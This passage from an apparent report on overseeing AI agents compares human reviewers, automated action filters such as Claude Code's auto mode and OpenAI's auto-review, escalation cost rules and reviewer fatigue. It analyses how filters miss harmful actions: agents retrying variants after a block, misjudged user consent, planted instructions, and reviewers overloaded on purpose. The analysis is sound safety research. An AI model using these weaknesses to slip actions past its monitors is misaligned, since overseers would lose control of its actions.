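Corrêa and colleagues give three reasons why human oversight might make decisions fairer. People may correct an AI's bias, can be held accountable for a decision in a way software cannot, and can respond to a person's circumstances with empathy. They also acknowledge that overseers may rely too heavily on the AI, or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it.

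The experiments count mainly against the first reason, though not all of their results are negative. Wilson and colleagues' participants weakened severe bias somewhat, and Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's participants moved unfair scores in the right direction. Accountability doesn't depend on a high catch rate. A rejected applicant can't hold an AI system liable because it has no legal personality, but naming an overseer makes it easier to establish who was responsible. Holding the overseer responsible is fair only if they have enough time and information to do the job properly.

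Empathy and context are harder to test. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher whose student keeps doing badly in exams. The teacher talks to the student, learns of a learning disability, an undiagnosed mental health problem or siblings who need care at home, and can offer an extended deadline or another form of assessment. An AI that applied the same standard to everyone would have penalised the student without accounting for these circumstances.

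None of the hiring experiments let reviewers use information the AI lacked. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately limited the AI to information that the professionals could also see, and the professionals couldn't phone an applicant to ask about a gap in the record. In interviews, the professionals said they added most by judging individual situations. The experiment couldn't test this because it had removed the information such judgements depend on.

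A human reviewer can also make a decision easier to contest. A rejected applicant may have evidence that was never in the file, and a reviewer with the authority to reopen the case can consider it. Complaints can also reveal patterns. Someone who suffers harm can't tell whether it was an isolated incident or part of wider discrimination, so *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes pooling individual reports and testing whether some groups report harm disproportionately often. On real vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, its method correctly identified the affected groups from comparatively few reports.

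Reviewers who are free to consider context can also show favouritism. Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, and they could have given a plausible reason for each override. The teacher might likewise find it easier to recognise hardship in students whose lives resemble her own. Every extension she grants could be justified, and someone would still have to count who asked and who received one to find out whether she was being fair.

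## Combining reviewers with automated filters

An automated filter is a rule, a classifier or a second model that allows, blocks or flags an agent's actions without a person. Anthropic and OpenAI both ship one with their coding agents. Software can read every tool call an agent makes, and it can count outcomes across thousands of cases more cheaply than a person can. Whether adding a human reviewer to a filter stops more harm depends largely on which can overrule the other.

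### Who can overrule whom

Suppose the filter flags a share f of harmful calls, and a person stops a share h of the harmful calls they read. If the person reads only what the filter flags and may let it through, a harmful call stays blocked only when the filter flags it and the person agrees:

joint catch rate = f × h

If the person also reads what the filter allowed, and either can veto, a harmful call gets through only when both miss it. Provided their errors are independent, this gives:

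joint catch rate = 1 − (1 − f) × (1 − h)

Anthropic found that its own filter caught 83% of one set of real cases. Assuming a careful human reviewer catches 90%, and that the two miss cases independently, together they catch 75% if the reviewer can overrule the filter and 98% if either can veto.

The table applies this to the earlier hypothetical of 1,000 calls, 20 of them harmful, with assumed false alarm rates of 0.4% for the filter and 5% for the reviewer.

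| | Harmful calls stopped (of 20) | Harmless calls stopped (of 980) | Calls the person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 16.6 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Person alone | 18.0 | 49.0 | 1,000 |
| Person can overrule the filter's flags | 14.9 | 0.2 | about 21 |
| Either can veto | 19.7 | 52.7 | about 980 |

A reviewer who can overrule the filter makes the pipeline slightly less safe than the filter alone, because the only change they can make is to release calls it has flagged. They also eliminate almost all false alarms, but must read 21 calls to do so.

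The bottom row looks best, but it assumes that a reviewer who reads 980 calls, nearly all harmless, still catches 90% of the harmful ones. If h falls to the 13.6% that Anthropic found among its testers, the filter and reviewer together stop 17.1 harmful calls, so reading the 980 calls stops only half a call more than the filter does alone.

### Misses in common

A filter's errors and a reviewer's errors are independent if the reviewer is as likely to catch a harmful call the filter missed as any other harmful call. Independence can be checked in Anthropic's seeded test because the company also counted how often its filter and the 1,053 testers disagreed.

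| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Filter allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The filter, the testers or both stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Independent errors would have given 90.5%. The difference is small because the filter blocked all but six of the 943. Still, the filter and the testers tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the filter blocked, but only 5.2% of the 116 it missed. With independent errors, they would have caught about 16 of those 116 instead of six.

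If every command were a separate case, chance would produce a gap that large about five times in 1,000. But Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, and if a handful account for most of the filter's misses, the evidence for shared errors is weaker.

If these testers could have vetoed commands that the filter allowed, they would have blocked six more in addition to its 937. Letting them overrule the filter would have removed most of its protection. They approved 800 of the commands it blocked, so if they had decided the same way, only 137 of the 1,053 would have stayed blocked.

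Neither number predicts how a rested reviewer would handle a few flagged items. The testers saw a prompt with no flag in the middle of a coding job. A reviewer of flagged items knows that something set off the filter, and harmful calls make up a far larger share of what they see. If one call in 1,000 is harmful, the filter in the table sends the reviewer about five calls per 1,000, and roughly one in six of those is harmful. Research on rare targets suggests that this higher rate should help the reviewer catch harmful calls. But five flags in six would still be false alarms, and a reviewer could learn to approve flagged calls without checking them carefully.

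One likely reason that reviewers and filters miss the same problems is that they read the same text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes a standard command, "make clean && make", whose effect depends on a file in the project. In one project the command deletes only files that the next build will recreate, but in another it deletes the source code and its history. A filter that receives only the command gets the same input in both cases, and so does a person looking at the approval prompt.

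Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks in which a tool the user had asked for also destroyed a protected file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With no approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% with Claude Code's filter. The researchers ran the filter with an OpenAI model in place of Anthropic's, so the second figure describes the design more than the product. A stricter filter, in which a capable model judged from the conversation and the command, reduced harm to 17.6% but also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

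Their remedy, Caper, first runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace with no network access. It then gives a model a short report of what changed, and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. Harm fell to 7.8%, and the model blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins. Asking the model to predict the effects instead of observing them reduced harm further, to 3.9%, but false alarms stayed at 61.8%. So observing the effects mainly helped the model recognise what was safe.

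The researchers designed these tasks around hidden harm, which favours a system built to expose it, and ran each task once. The advantage was smaller on a broader benchmark of 682 tasks. In Claude Code, 14.8% of those tasks ended in harm with the original filter and 10.0% with Caper in its place. Wu and colleagues did not test human reviewers, but their finding suggests that a reviewer who reads a report of effects could catch harm that a filter could not detect from the text, while one who reads a prompt the filter has already checked adds a second opinion on the same evidence.

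A reviewer and a filter can also come to share errors if one is exposed to the other's opinion. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, asked language models in twelve settings to act as a senior associate at an audit firm and estimate a balance in a client's accounts. The models were then told, without new evidence, that their estimates were too high or too low. They shifted their estimates when this came from the partner in charge, a colleague of equal rank or a reviewer from another firm, but in most settings not when it came from the client's finance chief. The experiment tested estimates rather than approval decisions, and it measured whether the estimates changed, not whether they were accurate. Still, if a reviewer can argue with the filter, the pipeline may record one opinion twice. Wang recommends allowing a model's judgement to change only in response to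 new evidence.

### Auto mode as a worked case

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example of a filter taking over most of a reviewer's work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes how the filter handles an action. In the example, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated lines of work on a software project. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks those that match a pattern, and proposes to delete them.

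The software applies allow rules first. It lets the agent read files and edit files inside the project folder without a check, since neither is likely to do lasting damage. It also follows narrow user-written rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, but ignores broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the filter. A call to delete branches on a shared server matches no allow rule, so it goes to the filter.

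A fast check answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the call, the same model checks it again, reasoning step by step before answering. The second check should block the deletion here because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only their local branches.

After a block, the software sends the refusal back to the agent with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. The user need not hear about blocks until there have been three in a row or 20 in a session. At that point, the software stops and asks them.

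Anthropic's filter receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary, so that it can't persuade the filter to approve an action, and tool results, which could contain planted instructions. Including the commentary and tool results made the filter worse at catching actions that overstepped the user's request. When the filter received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. With the inputs Anthropic chose, if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the filter can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

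Anthropic measured each check in March:

| | Fast check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls blocked (10,000 by employees) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overstepping actions missed (52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out, missed (1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The two checks follow the f × h formula, with a model in place of the human reviewer. The reasoned check can only release actions that the fast check has flagged. By these figures, it upheld about 89% of the correct flags on overstepping actions and only about 5% of the false ones. In 10,000 ordinary calls, that reduces interruptions from 850 to 40. Accepting more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions is a deliberate choice. OpenAI made a similar one for its automated code reviewer, reasoning that people bypass slow or noisy checks.

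The filter missed nine of the 52 actions (17%), so its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample is small because Anthropic drew it from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. This selection also limits the estimate because it excludes overstepping that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter correctly identified the danger but wrongly accepted something the user had said as consent. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the shared history, and approval of one action does not cover the next. Anthropic tried rewording the filter's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

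Returning refusals to the agent also lets it try again. Suppose an agent tries three variants of a harmful action, and the filter has an independent 17% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one gets through before the person hears of it is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. Real attempts are probably not independent, because the filter will tend to judge similar actions alike, and the agent may well give up after one refusal. But the catch rate per call overstates protection against an agent that keeps trying, which is a good reason to limit the number of blocks.

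### What the person can still do

Auto mode mixes the two arrangements. According to Anthropic's current documentation, users can overrule most blocks by approving an action from a list of recent refusals or by giving permission in the conversation. "You can force-push" is not enough, because the user also has to name the branch, and permission normally covers only one action. The filter should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

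Users can override the filter's blocks, but they get no routine chance to veto what it allows. They can write rules that require the agent to always ask them about certain actions, and according to Anthropic's configuration guide, those rules apply before the filter. Any other action the filter allows runs without asking the user. For calls not covered by such rules, the catch rate cannot exceed f, and each mistaken override lowers it further. Anthropic's articles give no figure for how often users override a correct block, so h is unknown for this product.

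Unattended runs have changed since the launch. In March, they ended when they reached the limit on blocks. According to the current documentation, the agent now keeps working without running the blocked action. This is more convenient overnight, but repeated blocks may not bring in a person.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans a week later, with advance notice to administrators of enterprise accounts. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive terminal and code-editor sessions start in auto mode on every plan, except in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law.

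The filter's miss rate varies widely between tests, and was 17% on the 52 real cases and 11% on the testers' commands. Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, tested it with synthetic cases designed to find its weaknesses. The miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the filter more information about the environment it protects.

The filter in Claude Code's auto mode did much worse when requests were unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested auto mode independently. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the filter missed 81% of the risky actions across 128 scenarios with ambiguous permission, partly because many of those actions were file edits that never went to the filter. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so the figure doesn't estimate the miss rate in ordinary work.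 But it is consistent with Anthropic's own account that the filter fails in judging what the user agreed to.

### Repair before escalation

*SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter for companies whose employees use language models. When the filter detects a biased or otherwise unacceptable answer, it rewrites the answer or generates a new one under tighter constraints. A person sees the case only if that fails.

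The evidence for this design is poor. The paper claims that the filter repairs 84% of violations, but its results cover only detection. All the data are synthetic. On one set, the filter detected all 45 policy violations with no false alarms. On another set, of business scenarios, the published rates imply that it blocked 15 of 22 unsafe cases and 22 of 28 harmless ones (78.6%). A plain list of forbidden keywords did better, blocking all 22 unsafe cases and only 14 harmless ones.

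Repairing biased text can also hide evidence of the bias. In one of Desai and colleagues' examples, a manager asks for help with a performance review, and the model's draft contains wording that suggests age prejudice. The filter rewrites the draft around deliverables and communication. The new text is better, but if the manager rated the employee low because of age, the low rating remains, now with neutral reasons attached. The person who might have questioned it never sees the first draft. It would be safer to log every repair, so that someone can later count whose reviews needed one.

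Coding agents use a different kind of repair, proposing another action when one is refused. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. The company's agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. A second model reviews only requests to go beyond those limits. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the second model, which denied seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials. The other three reached the user, who would have had to answer all 720 requests under manual approval.

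The second model denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its task. On real traffic, it approved 99.1% of requests. Like the approval rate of Claude Code's users, this figure doesn't measure how often unsafe requests are caught.

Here the pipeline rechecks the repaired action if it would cross the boundary, and someone can inspect the action's effects. A rewritten paragraph, however, only has to pass the filter that flagged its wording.

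### What each side judges better

The evidence for filters is strongest on volume and consistency. In Anthropic's test, the filter's block rate stayed flat however long a session had run, while testers who saw the command late in a session refused it less often. Filters are also faster. Caper's median decision took 3.2 seconds, while Hossain and colleagues' volunteers needed between 16 and 39 seconds, depending on the display. Consistency here means only that filters don't tire, since a model's answers can still vary from run to run, as Wu and colleagues point out.

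People should be better than automated filters at judging unstated intent and local context. The user knows whether "old branches" included the ones on the server, and a colleague knows that a database labelled "test" holds real orders. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Anthropic's filter fails mainly at judging consent, and the company says repeated blocks usually mean the filter lacks information about the user's infrastructure. Yan's participants, who judged requests against goals they understood, could clearly tell overreaching actions from necessary ones.

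None of this evidence shows that people catch what filters miss. In the one direct comparison, testers caught six of the 116 cases the filter missed, but the code wasn't theirs, so they had no local knowledge to apply. An experiment that showed a filter's misses to the people who own the systems would tell us more, but none of the studies above did this.

An automated filter can flag biased language in a single text, such as a slur or an age-coded phrase. Software can also count outcomes across many cases, but human reviewers have to decide which groups to compare and whether a gap between them has a legitimate explanation.

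Users can also guide the filter before it judges anything. In auto mode, they can list the storage and code repositories that their organisation trusts, and they can state limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the filter blocks attempts to upload code, even where its default rules would allow them, until the user lifts the restriction. This lets the filter account for the user's intent without a prompt for every call. Limits stated in conversation aren't fully reliable, because the software shortens long conversations and can drop the sentence that set the limit. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a rule that denies the action.

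### The argument for hard limits

When Anthropic published its results, Willison pointed out that a filter that catches 89% still lets 11% through. He doubted that any version of auto mode could protect a user from a malicious software package that the agent seems to have good reason to run. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

Such limits are attractive because they don't depend on anyone recognising danger. An agent with no network connection cannot send customer records to a stranger, even if the request looks harmless. Even the filter's category of never-approved actions is weaker than this, because the filter first has to recognise that an action belongs in it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the filter offers no deterministic guarantee and should complement good sandbox design, not replace it. Trębacz and colleagues add that testers found ways to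 mislead the filter into approving commands, and that it never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox.

Anthropic replies that the value of an imperfect filter depends on what it replaces. A filter that misses 17% of overstepping actions is a large improvement for someone who has switched off all approval prompts, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully. Anthropic also argues that sandboxes are safe but laborious, since each new capability needs configuring, and that any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

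Trębacz and colleagues report that when restrictions become too irritating, some users switch to a mode with no enforced limits. They add that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python", which meant the sandbox no longer protected them.

The reply also includes an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from another firm, Trajectory Labs. With auto mode on, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions succeeded against the Claude models tested. But even without auto mode or other added safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The filter therefore had almost nothing to stop, so the result is better evidence about the models than about the filter. The 720 attempts also covered only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times and all developed against an older Claude model.

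The two positions can be combined, since Claude Code's sandbox and its filter can run together. An agent that tidies a code project rarely needs the password to the customer database, so taking the password away seldom interferes with its work. Agents whose job is to change the customer database are harder to protect against, because they can't do that job without access. The remaining protection has to come from the filter, from a person, or from a way to undo the change.

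## Choosing which actions to send to a reviewer

A company whose agent works in its customer database can't have a person read every query. AWS recommends sorting actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions on its own. It also carries out medium-risk actions, but the software notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. In the online shop, looking up an order would belong in the first tier, changing a delivery address in the second and refunding €80 in the third.

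AWS argues that treating all actions alike either slows routine work or lets serious decisions go through without review. AWS is a vendor and offers no measurements to support this advice. The middle tier, in which the agent acts and an operator is notified, helps only if the operator can still undo the action when the notice arrives. An operator who learns of a wrong address before the parcel leaves can correct it, but not one who reads the notice the next morning, after the parcel has gone.

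Tiers are easy to explain and enforce, but they ignore how likely an action is to go wrong. A refund backed by a photograph of a broken kettle is in the same tier as a refund to a bank account the customer has never used. If the shop makes 300 refunds a day, the reviewer gets 300 requests, most of them like the one with the photograph. To tell these refunds apart, the pipeline has to take into account the probability of harm as well as its size.

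### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful and L the loss if it is. Letting the action through has an expected cost of p·L. Sending it to a reviewer costs c for the reviewer's time. If r is the reviewer's catch rate, an expected loss of p·(1 − r)·L remains. If f is the false alarm rate and each wrong rejection costs B, false alarms add (1 − p)·f·B. The expected cost of escalation is therefore:

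c + p·(1 − r)·L + (1 − p)·f·B

Escalation is cheaper than letting the action through when:

p·r·L > c + (1 − p)·f·B

The left side is the harm that the review prevents, and the right side is what the review costs. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > (c + f·B) ÷ (r·L + f·B)

Suppose, using invented costs, that a review costs €3, the reviewer rejects 10% of harmless actions, and each wrong rejection costs €20. The table shows the threshold for a reviewer who catches half of all harmful actions and for one who catches 13.6%, the rate Anthropic found among its testers.

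| Loss if the action is harmful | Escalate above this probability if r = 0.5 | Escalate above this probability if r = 0.136 |
|---|---|---|
| €80 | 11.9% | 38.8% |
| €10,000 | 0.10% | 0.37% |
| €1,000,000 | 0.0010% | 0.0037% |

A weaker reviewer should get fewer requests, because each review prevents less harm. An action with a 1% chance of causing a €10,000 loss has an expected loss of €100. A review by the better reviewer prevents €50 of that on average, and a review by the weaker one prevents €13.60. Most of the expected loss remains after the weaker reviewer's review, so a favourable result from the rule doesn't mean the action is safe.

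The rule compares review only with letting the action through, but a pipeline can also block the action. Blocking costs B whenever the action was harmless, or (1 − p)·B on average. With a possible loss of €10,000 and the better reviewer, the cheapest choice is to allow the action below a risk of 0.10%, review it between 0.10% and 0.30%, and block it above that. With the weaker reviewer, review is never the cheapest choice, and the company does better by allowing actions with a risk below about 0.20% and blocking the rest. If each wrong rejection costs €2,000, review by the weaker reviewer becomes the cheapest choice, but only when the risk is between about 13% and 17%.

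Published rules rest on different assumptions about the reviewer. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) compares only the cost of a person's time with the cost of an error. In the notation above, its rule is to escalate when p exceeds c ÷ L, which is 0.03% for the €10,000 action. This rule is right for a reviewer who never makes a mistake, but it sends an ordinary reviewer too many requests.

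*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) accounts for errors that remain after review. If one field in fifty is still wrong after a person has checked it, a field that is more than 98% likely to be right should go through unchecked, even if checking is free. The paper concludes that no single confidence threshold suits fields with different losses, review costs and reviewers. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which studies junior agents that can hand work to a senior one, adds the cost of the remaining steps to the decision. Its rule favours escalation early in a task, when finishing without help would still cost a lot.

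For very large losses, p is hard to estimate. With a possible loss of €1,000,000 and the weaker reviewer, the threshold is about one in 27,000. To be 95% confident that a type of action goes wrong less often than that, the company would need to observe about 80,000 of them with no harmful cases. Few companies have such a record, so always requiring approval is more sensible here than using a calculated rule.

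### Scores, probabilities and a model's confidence

Automated filters often give each action a risk score. The score is useful for ranking actions if harmful ones tend to score higher than harmless ones. It can be used as p, the probability of harm, only if it is also calibrated, so that, for example, about 1% of the actions scored at 1% turn out to be harmful. Scores may rank actions well even if a score of 60 out of 100 doesn't mean a 60% chance of harm.

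*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes one way to build such a score for content moderation. A second model learns from past cases to estimate whether the first model's decision is right. The developers choose the escalation threshold that costs least on a separate set of cases, calculating the cost of review from the reviewers' time and hourly pay. However, the method also assumes a perfect reviewer, because it counts every escalated wrong decision as corrected.

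An agent's stated confidence can be badly wrong, although asking for it would be a simpler way to choose actions for review. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 100 difficult programming tasks. Another agent built on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success | Chance that a correct solution got a higher estimate than a wrong one |
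|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The last column would be 50% if the estimates were random. A pipeline that sent the least confident cases to a reviewer would therefore have done little better than one that picked cases at random. These models date from early 2026 or before, and later ones may give better estimates. The study measured whether the code worked, not whether it was safe.

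Comparing several models' predictions would not have fixed the problem. Before any work began, all three models made the same pass-or-fail prediction for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. A drop in confidence during the work was also a poor signal, because Claude's estimates fell in 97% of runs, whether the run succeeded or failed.

Asking the second agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced overconfidence. It also seemed to improve how Claude and Gemini ranked solutions, although the sample was too small to be sure. Developers can instead recalibrate the estimates from past results, for example by treating a 73% estimate as 35% if solutions with that estimate work 35% of the time. This brought GPT's estimates close to the actual success rate but didn't change the order of the cases. If every task got the same 35% estimate, the estimates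 could match the overall success rate without helping developers choose which tasks to review.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence with all three methods it tested, and suggests that an agent tends to justify an action it has already committed to. The paper concludes that the scores can rank cases but need recalibration before anyone treats them as probabilities. Developers should probably test both ranking and calibration on their own agent's work.

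Models also differ in how much confidence they require before acting. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then either act on the prediction or escalate it. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases. They estimated that GPT-5-mini would escalate half the time when that accuracy was 53%, and GPT-5-nano when it was 91%. Two other models would have escalated more than half their decisions at any accuracy. A company that swaps one model for another could therefore send its reviewers far more or far fewer cases without changing any of its own rules.

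Good average calibration can hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's escalations implied an expected accuracy of 80%, close to its actual 78%. But the implied accuracy was as much as 38 percentage points too low in some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. Across all models and conditions, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations.

Models made better decisions when they were told that an error carried four times the penalty of an escalation and were given more room to reason. GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices between acting and escalating rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. Further training on worked penalty calculations brought another model, Qwen3.5-9B, to almost 100%, even on a type of task missing from its training. However, the prompt still stated the accuracy. When it didn't, the trained model invented accuracy figures and its score fell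 to about 84%. The model had learned to apply the threshold but still needed a reliable estimate of p from another source.

### Learning to defer

A pipeline can also learn from past cases when a person is likely to do better than the software. Researchers call this learning to defer. The system has one part that makes a decision and another that chooses whether to pass the case to a person. Developers train both on cases for which they know the correct answer and the person's answer. In the standard version, as Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set it out, the system defers when:

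P(the person is right about this case) ≥ P(the model's best answer is right)

Comparing the model's chance of being right with the reviewer's can select different cases than a confidence threshold would. Suppose a moderation model has a 70% chance of being right about a post in an unfamiliar dialect, and the available reviewer has a 65% chance. The model should keep that post. If the model has a 90% chance of being right about another post and the reviewer has a 97% chance, the model should send that post to the reviewer, even though a confidence threshold would send the first post before the second.

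The standard version treats all mistakes as equally bad, so it needs a measure of how bad each one would be before it can handle an agent's actions. It also usually assumes that the person answers independently, but a reviewer at an approval gate sees what the agent proposes and may accept it because of automation bias. A system trained on people's unaided answers could therefore overestimate how many mistakes they would catch at the gate.

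*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models how a person's reliability changes with workload, rather than making the common assumption that it stays constant. The simulated person improves over the first few cases and then declines towards a minimum. Only the cases the system passes on add to the person's workload, so the system has to account for whether passing one on now will make the person less reliable for a harder case later. Developers can also set a range for the share of cases that go to the person.

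In tests on four collections of images, this method was more accurate than existing ones at every level of human involvement. On one collection, the image classifier was right about 65% of the time, while the simulated person's accuracy could start at 90% and decline towards 40%. Late in such a session, even a difficult image might be better left to the classifier. But the tests simulated fatigue with the same type of curve that the method assumes, rather than measuring it in real people.

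Mou and colleagues built a system that learns how a person's accuracy changes over a session, rather than assuming a particular curve. It also receives the person's recent results when these are available. In image-labelling tests with simulated people whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators, it was 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than standard learning to defer. When they replayed the annotators' own answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest could be due to chance.

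Most of the gain came from knowing the usual pattern over a session. Withholding recent results reduced performance by at most 0.36 points, though they became more useful when a person departed from the pattern. That is encouraging for approval gates, where such results are scarce because nobody later checks most approvals. The system also can't detect that someone has recovered if it rarely asks them. Mou and colleagues warn that managers could use a record of each reviewer's mistakes to monitor individual workers, and recommend using it only for deferral decisions.

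A tired reviewer may also raise more false alarms. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of normal mammograms early in the morning but 71.7% late in the morning. The false-alarm rate, f in the escalation rule, therefore rose from about 17% to 28%. Tracking only missed harm would not reveal this increase.

### Limited capacity

Reviewers can read only a limited number of requests, even when they aren't tired. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits how many cases each person receives per batch, such as a working day. A monthly limit wouldn't be enough, because a reviewer can't use spare time from one day to handle requests that arrive later.

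When more actions exceed the threshold than the reviewer can handle, the pipeline should send those whose review has the largest net benefit, p·r·L − c − (1 − p)·f·B. Suppose the reviewer catches half of all harmful actions and the other costs are as before. One action has a 2% chance of causing a €500 loss, and another has a 0.2% chance of causing a €10,000 loss. Ranking by probability alone would put the first action ahead of the second, even though reviewing the first gains about €0.04 and reviewing the second gains about €5.

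Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, examines what happens when a coding agent's filter sends a tiring reviewer too many requests. Turan collected 125 actions, most of them deliberately difficult to classify, such as installing an unfamiliar package or running a disguised delete command. Turan alone labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A filter combining fixed rules with a language model gave each action a risk score, and Turan assigned a cost to each decision:

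| Turan's label | Cost of allowing | Cost of escalating |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

With these costs, escalating almost every action had the lowest total cost. This is unsurprising because two thirds of the chosen actions needed approval or blocking. The table also assigns no cost to a reviewer approving a harmful action. A real agent's actions are mostly harmless, so the same costs would favour letting many more through without review.

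Turan then simulated a reviewer whose catch rate depends on the number of requests so far, l, and a capacity, C:

r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02·max(0, l − C))

With a capacity of 25, this reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, half of those around the 50th request, and one in five from the 65th onwards. The simulation varied the filter's threshold and counted the dangerous actions that either the filter allowed or the reviewer approved.

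| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, escalating everything let more of the dangerous actions through than escalating about two thirds of actions. Harmless requests use up the reviewer's attention, so dangerous ones arrive when the catch rate is already low. These percentages count a missed package installation the same as a missed attempt to destroy data, so they don't show which policy would have caused the least damage.

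The result also depends on the order of the requests. If the simulated reviewer took the riskiest ones first, adding less risky ones at the end could not increase the danger let through. The earlier reviews would be unchanged, and even the exhausted reviewer would catch a fifth of any dangerous actions among the additions. A company with a queue of waiting requests could therefore sort it by expected loss before deciding to leave any requests unreviewed. Sorting is less useful when requests arrive one at a time and each agent must wait for an answer.

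No people took part in the experiment. Turan assumed that fatigue follows the formula, and acknowledges that the finding about excessive escalation follows from that assumption. The simulated reviewer also performs better than Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions, catching at least 20% of dangerous actions compared with their roughly 17%. If reviewers miss most dangerous actions from the start, sending them fewer requests to preserve their attention will help less.

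Turan also reports only moderate agreement about which actions are risky among three language models acting as reviewers, with a score of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models were instructed to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, and the pragmatic one labelled 87 actions safe while the cautious one labelled 45. This is weak evidence about disagreement between people, since the models were given different instructions. It does suggest that a filter's score partly depends on whose tolerance for risk its developers wrote into the prompt.

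Limited attention can also be exhausted deliberately, which is another reason to avoid escalating routine actions.

### How often a long task should stop for a check

During a multi-step task, an agent can ask for confirmation after each step, only at the end, or at points in between. In *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculate which points would save the user the most time. They first watched eight people use existing agents on five tasks. When a result was wrong, people usually went back through the record to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the later steps.

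The model assumes that once a step goes wrong, everything after it is wrong too. If each step has a 91% chance of being right, a 12-step task has only a 32% chance of finishing without an error (0.91¹²). A check after four steps has a 69% chance of finding everything in order, and if it doesn't, there are at most four steps to search and redo. For each possible next checkpoint, the model adds up:

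expected time = time to confirm + P(no error)·(time for the rest) + P(error)·(time to find, correct and redo + time for the rest)

The method works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule of checks with the lowest total time. The chance of success and the times for confirmation and repair can differ from step to step, so the schedule has more checks where steps are more likely to fail. It has fewer checks when confirmations take longer and more when repairs take longer.

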